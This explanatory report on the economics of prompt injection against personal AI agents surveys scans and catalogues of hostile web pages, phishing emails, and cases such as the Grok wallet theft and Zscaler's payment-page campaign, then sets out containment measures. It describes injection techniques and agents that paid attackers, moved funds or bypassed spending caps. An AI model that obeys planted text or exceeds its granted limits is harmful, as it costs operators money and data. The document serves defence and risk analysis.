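Competition could especially hurt criminals who attack agents. Anyone can copy a good injection from a published test, and the weakest agents will tend to obey every copy, so the agents most likely to obey an attacker are also the most likely to have been robbed already by someone else. If ten criminals shared the same victims, v would fall from $500 to $50 and the break-even point would rise to ten million agents.

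There is good reason to be cautious about this reassurance. The dog's-name attack fails because looking up the names of a million dogs costs more than the names are worth, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to reduce that kind of cost. In an injection, the victim's own agent may even look up the information at the victim's expense. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning still holds, since an attack has to pay on average whatever the technology, but the costs they had in mind in 2011 are a poor guide to costs in 2026.

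### How varied installations lower the success rate

Florêncio and Herley also argue that varied defenses can protect people better than strong ones. Users can be careless without much harm if they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough of them to be profitable. OpenClaw has some of this variety because operators choose their own models, tools and permissions, so a text that exploits a quirk of one model may not work on another.

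The same attack can work better on an agent at some moments than at others. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a fake panel of market indicators changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it was about to hold a stock, but only 12% when it was about to buy. An attacker who can't see what the freelancer's agent is doing can't time the attack for when it is most likely to work.

One public test suggests that s can be far below the assumed 1%. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent called Fiu that anyone could email to try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or incident responders, and the secret never leaked.

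If the 6,000 attempts had been independent, the absence of any successes would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At 0.05%, the web campaign would need 20 million agents to break even. Bulk email would need one recipient in 2,500 to have an agent, about four times the share estimated above, so neither campaign would be profitable.

But the attempts were far from independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. When Fiu processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated exercise. It also had instructions not to reply, to save money, so people learned little from their failures.

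The target was also unusually well protected. The instructions named the secret file, and everyone was asking for it. An attacker who wants a customer list can send a request that looks like normal work, which is how Varonis got its agent to hand over company records. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but he suspects that smaller models would have done worse, and he still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. His result is best read as evidence about a strong model with a clear rule. It provides little evidence about the average installation, which determines how much a bulk attacker earns.

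### Turning access into money

An attacker who controls an agent still has to make money from it. Herley argues that this is much harder than most people think, and that the difficulty explains why many technically possible attacks remain rare.

Stolen bank passwords are the clearest example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule lasts for one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. This limit would also help explain why stolen bank logins have sold for a tiny fraction of the account balance.

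Florêncio and Herley include this obstacle in their formula. In the profit model's terms, v = (1 − f)·g, where g is the amount an attacker takes and f is the share of such thefts that the bank or card company stops. If the attacker takes $5,000 each time and the bank stops 90% of the thefts, v is the assumed $500. If the agent could spend only $500 on the freelancer's card and the issuer stopped the same 90%, v would be $50. A low card limit therefore makes her less profitable to attack and reduces what she can lose.

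Other kinds of access are worth less than they seem. An attacker who controls an email account may be able to reset the owner's bank password, but only if the bank has that address on file, the attacker can find the username, and the bank requires no other verification. Most stolen email accounts fail at least one of these conditions. The freelancer's contracts might matter a great deal to her clients but still have no obvious buyer.

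In Wang and Saxena's trading experiment, each successful text led the agent to commit about $16,000, or 80% of its budget, in the direction the attacker wanted, but none of that money went to the attacker. To profit, the attacker would have to place a bet beforehand, for example by selling the stock short (borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price). That requires capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker in their threat model does not have.

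But some of Herley's examples are out of date. He mentions ransomware as just one possible strategy, and it has since become a major criminal business. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible and don't require a mule. An agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, or to a command line on a company laptop, could therefore be worth far more than $500 to an attacker. The freelancer's agent has neither, so Herley's reasoning about reversible payments probably still applies to her.

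### Choosing victims, and choosing another method

Instead of attacking everyone, an attacker can target only operators who look profitable, but he needs a way to recognise them. Herley shows how hard this becomes when profitable victims are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

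One in 10,000 is also the share of email users assumed above to have an agent, and only some of those agents would be worth hijacking. But agents can be unusually easy to spot, because a control panel on the public internet or an account on Moltbook identifies an operator much better than an age or a postcode does. The freelancer can make herself harder to pick out by not mentioning the agent in her email signature and not letting it reply to strangers. This doesn't protect her from a bulk mailing, because the sender doesn't need to know who has an agent.

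Criminals have limited time, so even a profitable attack can go unused if another one pays better, as Florêncio and Herley note. In their example, thieves had little reason to use a clever trick against the PIN on European payment cards while shops in Europe also accepted American cards without that protection.

Infostealers and malicious skills are the obvious alternatives to prompt injection for attacking agents, and neither depends on how a model responds to an email. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* reports that criminals were already discussing skills as a way to build botnets, networks of hijacked computers. An attacker who already has a working method like these would need a good reason to switch to prompt injection.

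One such reason is that an injection sent by email can reach a careful person who installs nothing, while infostealers and skills usually need the operator to install or run something. If operators become more cautious about skills and ClawHub's screening improves, injection could become the better choice for criminals even if it gets no more effective.

Some attackers don't care about profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude people who act out of revenge, curiosity or a wish for attention, and so does the profit model. Deleting the freelancer's files earns nothing, but an angry former client might still try it. Failed attacks can also be expensive for the operator. Irarrázaval's test cost more than $500 in model fees, or about 8 cents an email, and Google suspended the agent's Gmail account for three days. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent to send, the operator would pay about 800 times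 that for the agent to read it.

### Why one operator's carelessness affects everyone

A bulk attacker earns the average return across all targets, so every operator's choices affect the risk to the others. A careless installation makes attacking everyone more profitable, and most of the added risk falls on other operators, which economists call an externality.

If there are 500,000 agents and each has the assumed 1% chance of obeying the planted text, the web campaign would lose $2,500, so a criminal who calculated this would not run it. If one operator in ten then switches to a model that obeys 17% of the time, the rate per attack calculated for Nemotron, the average rises to 2.6%. The campaign would then earn $6,500, of which $1,500 is profit.

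The campaign then also reaches the other 450,000 agents. Of the 13 expected successes, between four and five are against operators who changed nothing. Their agents are as secure as before, but an attacker now has a reason to target them. With these numbers, the campaign turns from a loss to a profit if just one operator in 16 is careless.

If most operators protect their agents well enough, the campaign becomes unprofitable, which also protects careless operators who have done nothing. Florêncio and Herley describe this as free riding. Each operator has a reason to leave the work to others, but if too many do, the protection disappears.

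An individual operator can have very little incentive to secure an agent. In the web campaign, the freelancer's chance of being a victim is 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. Assuming a successful attack would cost her $5,000, her expected loss is 5 cents. If securing the agent removed the risk completely but took an afternoon worth $200 to her, the work would pay for itself only after 4,000 such campaigns. Leaving the agent as it is therefore looks reasonable for her, but the attack is profitable because thousands of operators make the same choice.

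Her agent reads every email she receives, so if one hostile email gets through the spam filter, her chance of becoming a victim is the full 1% and her expected loss is $50. Four such campaigns would justify the afternoon's work. An operator whose agent only reads a few chosen websites has much less to gain from the same effort, which may be why general warnings about agent security persuade so few people.

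A user could also put off security spending until a threat becomes real, which can be rational according to work by Böhme and Moore that Florêncio and Herley cite. Herley observes that bulk attacks are hard to hide because a message that reaches millions of people also reaches researchers and software developers. A user who expects not to be among the first victims can therefore hope for a warning and a fix before she is attacked.

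That hope is much weaker for agents that run on a schedule. A criminal can send the same email to everyone within an hour, and each agent may act on it at its next check, long before anyone has published a warning. The freelancer would be among the first victims. Waiting makes more sense for attacks that spread slowly, such as a malicious skill, because she could wait a few weeks before installing it.

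Careful operators can't fully escape the externality. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, the project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, says there is "no perfectly secure set-up" and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his own business. If even a well-configured agent might obey a hostile text, its operator's risk depends partly on how many attacks other people's agents make worthwhile.

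## What attacks on agents have been seen so far

Several security companies reported in 2026 that attackers were already using prompt injection "in the wild", meaning outside the laboratory. Some press summaries then turned these reports into stories of hijacked agents and stolen money. Most of the reports establish much less than that, and four questions help to work out how much:

1. Did the researchers find hostile text?
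2. Did an agent read it?
3. Did the agent act on it?
4. Did anyone lose money?

Researchers can answer the first question by scanning web pages. They need a visitor log from the page or a transcript from the agent for the second, a record of tool calls for the third, and a bank statement or a transfer on a public blockchain for the fourth. The last three questions match r, s and v in the profit model, so researchers who answer only the first learn almost nothing about what attackers earn.

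### Scans of the public web

Google described the largest scan in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers that explain prompt injection, so the search alone could not identify attacks. Gemini then classified the intent of each match and judged whether it seemed out of place in the document, and people checked the results.

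Much of the remaining text had no criminal purpose. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone, add context to a summary or recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it shows is a site owner's experiment. Several sites had commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed. It saw few attacks using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

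The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion, even if they were no more common. The increase is some evidence of growing interest in these attacks, but it doesn't show how common they are.

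Google's post about malicious web pages describes no agent that read one. It therefore doesn't establish the claim in AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' agents.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases, and added pages from Censys and Shodan. They reviewed the 31,206 matches and found that 15,387 were real injections.

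| Purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Changing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one injection can have several purposes. Nearly all the injections in the disruption row asked for useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Only 157 in that row contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. The study has no category for payment fraud.

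Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material such as job adverts, and 1.4% were in comments and other text from visitors. Anyone who can post a comment on a web page could put an injection there, but few people seem to have done so.

In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. If the freelancer's agent opened 100 random pages a day, it would encounter one about every three and a half years. At most 151 pages, or one in eight million, contained destructive commands or attempts to steal data. The true rates are higher if the search missed injections with unusual wording. The rates are also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can steer agents to his page.

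The team also tested what happens when a model reads such a page, by having 13 models summarise it across 5,200 trials. Some smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. This partly answers the third question, since the test covered only summarising.

### Catalogues of hostile pages

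Security companies have studied smaller numbers of pages in more detail. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) uses the company's own monitoring data and lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing a prompt injection. Some attackers used white text on a white background, while others split a command across several parts of the page, repeated it in different languages or assembled it with code after the page had loaded.

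Unit 42 describes 12 cases plus one earlier discovery, a scam advert for "military glasses" from December 2025, which is the most elaborate of them all. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve the advert. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in actual use.

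Four of the 12 cases involved money. The hidden text told agents to buy a subscription, make a donation, order a $45 pair of running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 rates all four as high severity and commands to delete data as critical. It has little information about which attacks succeed, so it bases these ratings on what the attacker wanted, and a command to delete a database is rated critical even if none of the agents that read it have one.

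Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the intents that Unit 42 recorded, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. In the academic study, destructive commands were about 1% of injections. The definitions differ, but the gap may have more to do with sampling, because a security company's systems look for dangerous pages while Common Crawl collects pages of every kind. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages behind its percentages, so they can't show how often an agent would encounter such text.

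It is difficult to decide what to count as a prompt injection. Unit 42's article starts with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A simple scan might count that note as an injection because it is an instruction to AI systems on a public web page.

In April, the security company Forcepoint published the next catalogue, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten pages the company found with four search phrases. Two of the pages contained requests for money, one a request for a secret access key, and one a command to delete what looks like a backup folder. Most of the others were attempts to stop the AI from answering, in one case by having it write a poem about corn, or to redirect visitors or promote someone.

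Some of these pages may be less hostile than they look. The page with the request for a key also instructed the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so it could be part of a puzzle. The $5,000 PayPal request came from a site that Unit 42 had already listed. Sewani thinks the request's exact amount and detailed steps show that it was ready for use. The request could equally be a prank, since a serious thief would probably avoid a personal payment link that PayPal can trace and block.

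Sewani also suspects that organised tools are behind the attacks, because different sites share the same wording. In the academic study, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, but this could just mean that people copy each other's phrases and reuse them across their own pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

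Sewani concludes that each case ends in a real-world action, and a later Forcepoint page, *Prompt injection attacks*, calls the ten payloads "working attacks". Neither page identifies an agent that carried out any of the payloads. Like Unit 42's catalogue, the Forcepoint report answers only the first of the four questions.

### Whether agents paid in the Zscaler campaigns

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that look like better evidence of crime. The first used a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that developers and their agents would find it when they looked for help with installation errors.

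According to the page, using the library required a $3 developer licence. It included instructions, outside the visible area, for agents to fix the error by buying the licence. The same offer appeared in the structured data that search engines read. An agent could pay by card through Stripe or send cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ETH) to a fixed wallet address. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam could also work on people.

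Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories on GitHub, each of which led to a similar site. One of these was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described four months earlier, so adding up the cases reported by different companies would count some twice. The overlap also suggests that one person or group kept the scheme going for several months, which is stronger evidence of a real criminal attempt than a single odd page would be.

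Zscaler's report doesn't show that any agent paid. It says that the wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested, and suggests that the attacker may have used the same address in earlier attacks. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* likewise reports that the receipts didn't match the requested 0.0012 ETH. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* does say that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but it is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

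The mismatch is also evidence that the page had no human victims, because it asked people for the same small amount. Some victims could still have lost money through Stripe card payments, which would not appear in the cryptocurrency wallet and which Zscaler reports nothing about. There is good evidence that someone tried to get money from agents, but no evidence that anyone succeeded.

The claim that agents paid probably comes from Zscaler's laboratory test. The company built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit and sent it to the page in a sandbox, with no real money. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the worst result in the public competition on indirect injection. Zscaler doesn't report how often it repeated the test, so the success rate per attempt is unknown.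 The company calls the results "measurable real-world impact", which is misleading because the test ran in a sandbox.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspects the attacker chose the $3 price to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits of typical agents. At that price, however, the attacker would need 1,667 sales to recover the $5,000 assumed in the profit model. Either the sites cost much less than that, which is plausible because some of the code looks AI-generated, or the attacker was testing the method.

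Spending limits may not hold. In a laboratory test by Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to recommend the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

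Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that a man lost about $2.1 million after a wrong recommendation of this kind. He asked ChatGPT where to exchange a cryptocurrency token, received a link to a phishing site, connected his wallet and approved unlimited spending. The answer to the fourth question is yes here, but nobody has shown that planted text caused the recommendation. ChatGPT may have picked up the false address in some other way, and the man approved the transaction himself.

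### Injections in emails, résumés and buttons

For the freelancer, hostile email matters more than hostile web pages. The clearest public example is a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on October 7, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, each message targeted both the recipient and an AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like ordinary internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, which would steal login details or install malware if opened. Hidden text was meant to make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent in its summary.

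This attack doesn't require the agent to have a payment tool or a command line. If the agent told the freelancer on Telegram that an urgent message was waiting, she might trust the warning because it came from her own agent. Barracuda also describes an invoice with hidden instructions for the AI to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda doesn't say how widespread the campaign was, and it reports no case of an assistant obeying or a person losing money.

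More such email may follow. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. A tool is weaker evidence of attacks than a hostile message, since criminals can build or advertise tools that nobody uses.

Outside email, people have mostly used injections to gain an advantage. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists several examples. Microsoft found that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make AI assistants remember the companies. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden injections in about 1% of them. In July 2026 a man suing a surgical practice in Connecticut used tiny white text in a court document to tell any AI that read it to agree with him, and the court sanctioned him.

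These uses may be more common than theft because they are easier to profit from. A company that gets a favourable mention earns money through ordinary sales, and a job applicant only needs an interview, so neither has to move stolen money. The Microsoft example is the most relevant to personal agents, since an instruction in persistent memory could influence an agent's recommendations for months.

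### Cases in which an agent acted

The best-documented theft by prompt injection took place in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. Bankr, the service behind the bot, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and so Grok's account had one too, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains. The attack combined a change in permissions with a hidden instruction:

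1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which apparently widened its permission to transfer funds.
2. He posted a message to Grok on X in Morse code.
3. Grok interpreted the message as a valid instruction to transfer funds.
4. Through Grok's link with Bankrbot, three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB went to the attacker.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists press reports with both figures. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, about 80% of the money came back after someone identified and contacted the attacker. If the tokens were worth $175,000, the lasting loss was about $35,000. These details come from news reports and summaries, some machine-written, but the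 sources agree on the main events.

This case passes all four questions, but it differs from an attack on the freelancer in two ways. Anyone on X could address Grok publicly, but strangers can't message her agent directly. The wallet also held cryptocurrency, so the attacker didn't need a bank or a money mule. Still, the case shows that an injection can lead to a real theft when an agent accepts text from strangers and can move money that is hard to recover.

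Hart (2026), in *The AI security nightmare is here and it looks suspiciously like lobster*, reports a different incident, in which a hacker tricked an AI workflow at Cline, a popular coding tool, into installing OpenClaw on people's computers. An agent in Cline's workflow read the hacker's text and acted on it; OpenClaw was only the software installed. Hart describes the result as a funny stunt and a sign of what could follow.

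| Report or incident | Hostile text found | Agent read it | Agent acted | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Yes | Only in tests | Only in tests | Not shown |
| Unit 42 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sewani | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Zscaler | Yes | Only in a sandbox | Only in a sandbox | Not shown |
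| Barracuda's phishing emails | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly returned |

As of early November 2026, there seems to be no public report confirming that anyone has used prompt injection to steal from an OpenClaw user. The OpenClaw injection that MITRE describes was a demonstration by HiddenLayer. Criminals have profited from interest in personal agents, but the confirmed cases involve older methods such as malicious skills. For example, from April to June, criminals offered a fake trading agent with "claw" in its name and used the installer to steal crypto wallet passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (2026).

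### What these sources can't see

The biggest gap in the evidence is private email. Outside researchers can't scan the freelancer's mailbox the way Google scanned the web, and the profit model predicts that attacks will become profitable soonest in email. Companies that filter email see some of the messages, but they usually can't see what a customer's agent did after reading one. An OpenClaw operator has both the message and the agent's transcript, but probably few operators compare them unless something has already gone wrong, and no company collects the results from all installations.

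Social media is another gap in the data, even though the Grok theft started with a post on X. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or turn crawlers away, which excludes most of X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Google has seen injections on social media and promised a separate study, but apparently had not published it by early November. Private chat groups are even harder to observe.

The scans also depend on recognisable phrases, so they would miss a polite request for the week's customer export, which worked on Varonis's test agent. They are best at finding crude attacks, which may partly explain why most of the attacks they found were crude.

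The academic study's web archive dates from October 2025, a month before Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw. The study found few attempts by site owners to steal data, but this was before personal agents became popular, and the number may have changed a good deal since.

Most of the other reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all name their own products in theirs. These companies have a reason to choose alarming examples and headlines, but the pages they found are still real. Google sells security services too, but it also sells AI models, so it has some reason to reassure people. The academic study is a useful check because, like Google, it found many disruptive or protective texts and very few attempts at theft.

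No OpenClaw theft has been confirmed, but how much that should reassure operators depends on how often thefts become public. If each theft had an independent 1% chance of leading to a confirmed report, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no reports after 100 thefts, but only a 5% chance after 300. Several dozen thefts could then easily have gone unnoticed, but thousands would be very unlikely. If only one theft in 1,000 became public, there would be a 37% chance of no confirmed case even after 1,000 thefts.

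The reporting rate may well be that low for small amounts. If the freelancer's agent paid $3 for a fake developer licence, she might not notice the charge on her card statement, and her bank would have no reason to connect it to a web page her agent had read.

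## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Because the freelancer might not notice a small theft, she should decide in advance how much damage a successful injection could do. NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw that runs its agents in containers, takes the same approach. Its *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and considers what a fully compromised agent could still do.

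An operator can limit the damage in seven steps. The first is choosing where the agent runs, because an agent on her everyday computer may be able to undo any limit she stores there.

### A separate machine, virtual machine or container

A separate machine has its own disk. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system. A container isolates programs and files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic points out that a kernel flaw could therefore let a program escape the container, so a virtual machine gives stronger protection than a container.

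All three protect local files. In the Android Authority test, the agent found a bank statement in the documents folder, but the freelancer's server has no such folder. However, the agent can't work on her documents unless she copies them over or shares a folder, and sharing a folder weakens the isolation. According to Docker, changes to a folder shared directly with one of its sandboxes appear on the host at once. A hijacked agent could therefore leave a harmful script there for her to run later. OpenClaw gives its containers write access to extra shared folders unless the operator specifies read-only.

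Running the agent on a separate computer doesn't protect the user's email, because the messages are on the mail company's servers. The agent reaches them with a login token, and the company generally accepts a valid token from any computer. A hijacked agent can therefore search and forward the same mail from a separate computer as it could from the user's laptop.

A container with broad credentials has the same weakness. It restricts files and processes but permits requests to the mail service that carry a valid token, so an agent whose token allows it to delete every message can still do so. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar point about NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw. The sandbox can limit the damage from a malicious skill, but it can't prevent every hidden side effect within the permissions it grants.

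### Separate accounts

The freelancer can give the agent its own address and forward only client mail to it, instead of connecting her main mailbox. At 80 emails a day, her main mailbox would collect about 146,000 messages in five years. If the agent's mailbox deletes everything after 30 days, it will never hold more than about 2,400 for a thief to take. The forwarding rule can also leave out password resets, which an attacker could use to take over her other accounts.

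The browser needs the same separation. An older edition of OpenClaw's *Security* recommends a dedicated browser profile, if possible without a password manager, because the agent can act in any account the profile is logged in to.

Separate accounts don't protect recent client mail, and they make the agent less useful. The agent can't find an invoice from last year, and messages from an unfamiliar address may confuse clients.

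### Read-only access

A read-only token stops a hijacked agent from sending or deleting mail. The freelancer should set this limit at the mail service, where it applies to any program that uses the token. Switching off the agent's send tool is weaker, because the agent could still run a command that uses the same token to contact the mail service directly.

Read-only access doesn't prevent theft by other routes, such as a web request that leaks a contract. The freelancer also has to send, file and delete messages herself, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant.

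### Credentials outside the agent's reach

A token on the agent's disk is worth stealing because it works elsewhere until the operator revokes it. A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the real token outside the container:

1. The agent has a placeholder with no value to a thief.
2. It sends its request to the proxy, which runs outside the container.
3. The proxy checks the request, adds the real token and forwards it to the service.

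NanoClaw uses a proxy called Agent Vault, made by OneCLI. According to *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault* (Cohen, 2026), Agent Vault replaced an earlier proxy that held every secret in memory. For tools that won't start without a credential file, NanoClaw supplies one containing a placeholder. OpenClaw also has protected secrets and an optional proxy for them, but the project warns that the agent can still read any old plain-text copy of a password left in a file it can open.

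This step would have defeated the rankaj weather skill, which would have found only placeholders in the key file. But a hijacked agent can still make any request that the real token permits. OneCLI, which sells this type of protection, says its proxy defends against misuse of access with rules that block or limit requests. If each request fetched one message and the proxy allowed 20 requests an hour, stealing 2,400 messages would take five days. The freelancer's agent needs to read only three or four messages an hour, so the limit wouldn't affect its normal work.

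A proxy is another program for the operator to maintain, and some tools don't work through one. The machine that runs the proxy also needs protection, since it has access to all the real tokens.

### Outgoing connections and recipients

The strictest limit is to give the agent's container no network connection, so that commands and skill scripts running there can't send data directly to an attacker. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* lists no network access as the default for its Docker and Podman containers. However, the gateway, which holds the chat connections, runs outside the container, so the agent could still send out a private file, such as a contract, in a chat message.

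A list of approved sites is more practical, but it has gaps. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub and Telegram among the destinations that NemoClaw allows by default. Attackers can open accounts on both, and a list that only names sites allows traffic to their accounts as well as the operator's.

Attackers can also steal data without going through a website. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes 205 attacks on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, of which 113 succeeded. Data theft succeeded 80% of the time. The routes included email and DNS tunnelling, which hides data in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses.

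The freelancer can restrict the agent's email to approved recipients. If an injected message causes it to try to send her contracts to an unknown address, the mail system rejects the attempt. The restriction also blocks replies to new clients, so she has to add each one herself. Automatically allowing replies to anyone who has written first would also let the agent reply to the attacker. The restriction must cover copied recipients and calendar guests too, because invitations can carry data. It won't help if an attacker takes over an approved client's account.

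An agent's ability to send messages needs a similar limit. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the message tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. Text planted in a Discord group could therefore cause an agent to send a WhatsApp message. The operator can confine messages to the current conversation, but OpenClaw notes that this doesn't restrict what the agent can read, and that it isn't a substitute for limits on the agent's commands.

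### Spending caps

A spending cap works best where the agent can't change it, such as with the card issuer. An instruction in the agent's settings is much weaker. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw that let a hijacked model save unsafe settings because OpenClaw's list of protected settings was incomplete. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool involved can no longer write settings. Agents now request changes through another tool, but a session with full access can still make permitted changes without asking the operator.

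Suppose the freelancer gives the agent a card with a limit of $50 a month. A thief could still make 16 purchases of $3, but the freelancer would lose at most $50 from the card. If every operator set this limit, bulk email aimed at cards would lose money under the earlier assumptions, because each mailing costs $100 and would bring in at most $50. The limit doesn't protect data or cryptocurrency, and it would stop the agent from buying a $120 train ticket.

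The model account and any other paid service the agent can use also need spending caps. But attackers can deliberately use up a low cap. At 8 cents an email, the cost in Irarrázaval's test, 625 junk emails would exhaust a $50 monthly model budget and stop the agent for the rest of the month.

### Who may message the agent

Most OpenClaw chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message until the operator approves that person. NanoClaw can silently drop messages from strangers, ask an administrator about them or let everyone in. If it refuses a sender under these rules, it also keeps that person's messages out of the agent's later input. OpenClaw needs a separate setting to filter quoted replies and earlier messages from people who aren't on the allowlist.

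These controls stop strangers from trying one attack after another in a chat. They don't stop attacks that come through emails, web pages or an approved person's hijacked account. The freelancer also has to approve new clients before they can reach the agent by chat.

### OpenClaw's sandbox and NanoClaw's containers

People who run OpenClaw can put the whole gateway in a container or sandbox only the tools. If they put everything in one container, the host's files are safer, but the agent's commands run alongside the gateway's credentials. NanoClaw puts each agent session in a container and keeps the main program outside.

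| | OpenClaw's tool sandbox | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | File tools, commands and optionally the browser | The agent session and its tools |
| Number of containers | One per agent, one per session or one shared by all | One per active session |
| Network | None by default with Docker or Podman | Web traffic through the proxy; blocking other connections is optional |
| The agent's working files | Hidden, read-only or writable | Writable, including memory; its own configuration is read-only |
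| Credentials | Held by the gateway, with an optional proxy | Held in an outside vault |
| Main way around the isolation | Commands that the operator allows on the host | Extra shared folders that the operator approves |

The main difficulty with OpenClaw is choosing the right settings. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* explains that the sandbox can be off, cover every session, or cover every session except the main one. The last option would leave some unattended work outside the sandbox, because the default Proactive check runs in the main conversation. An operator whose agent reads mail from strangers should cover every session. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* also describes a setting called elevated, which lets chosen tools run outside an ordinary sandbox.

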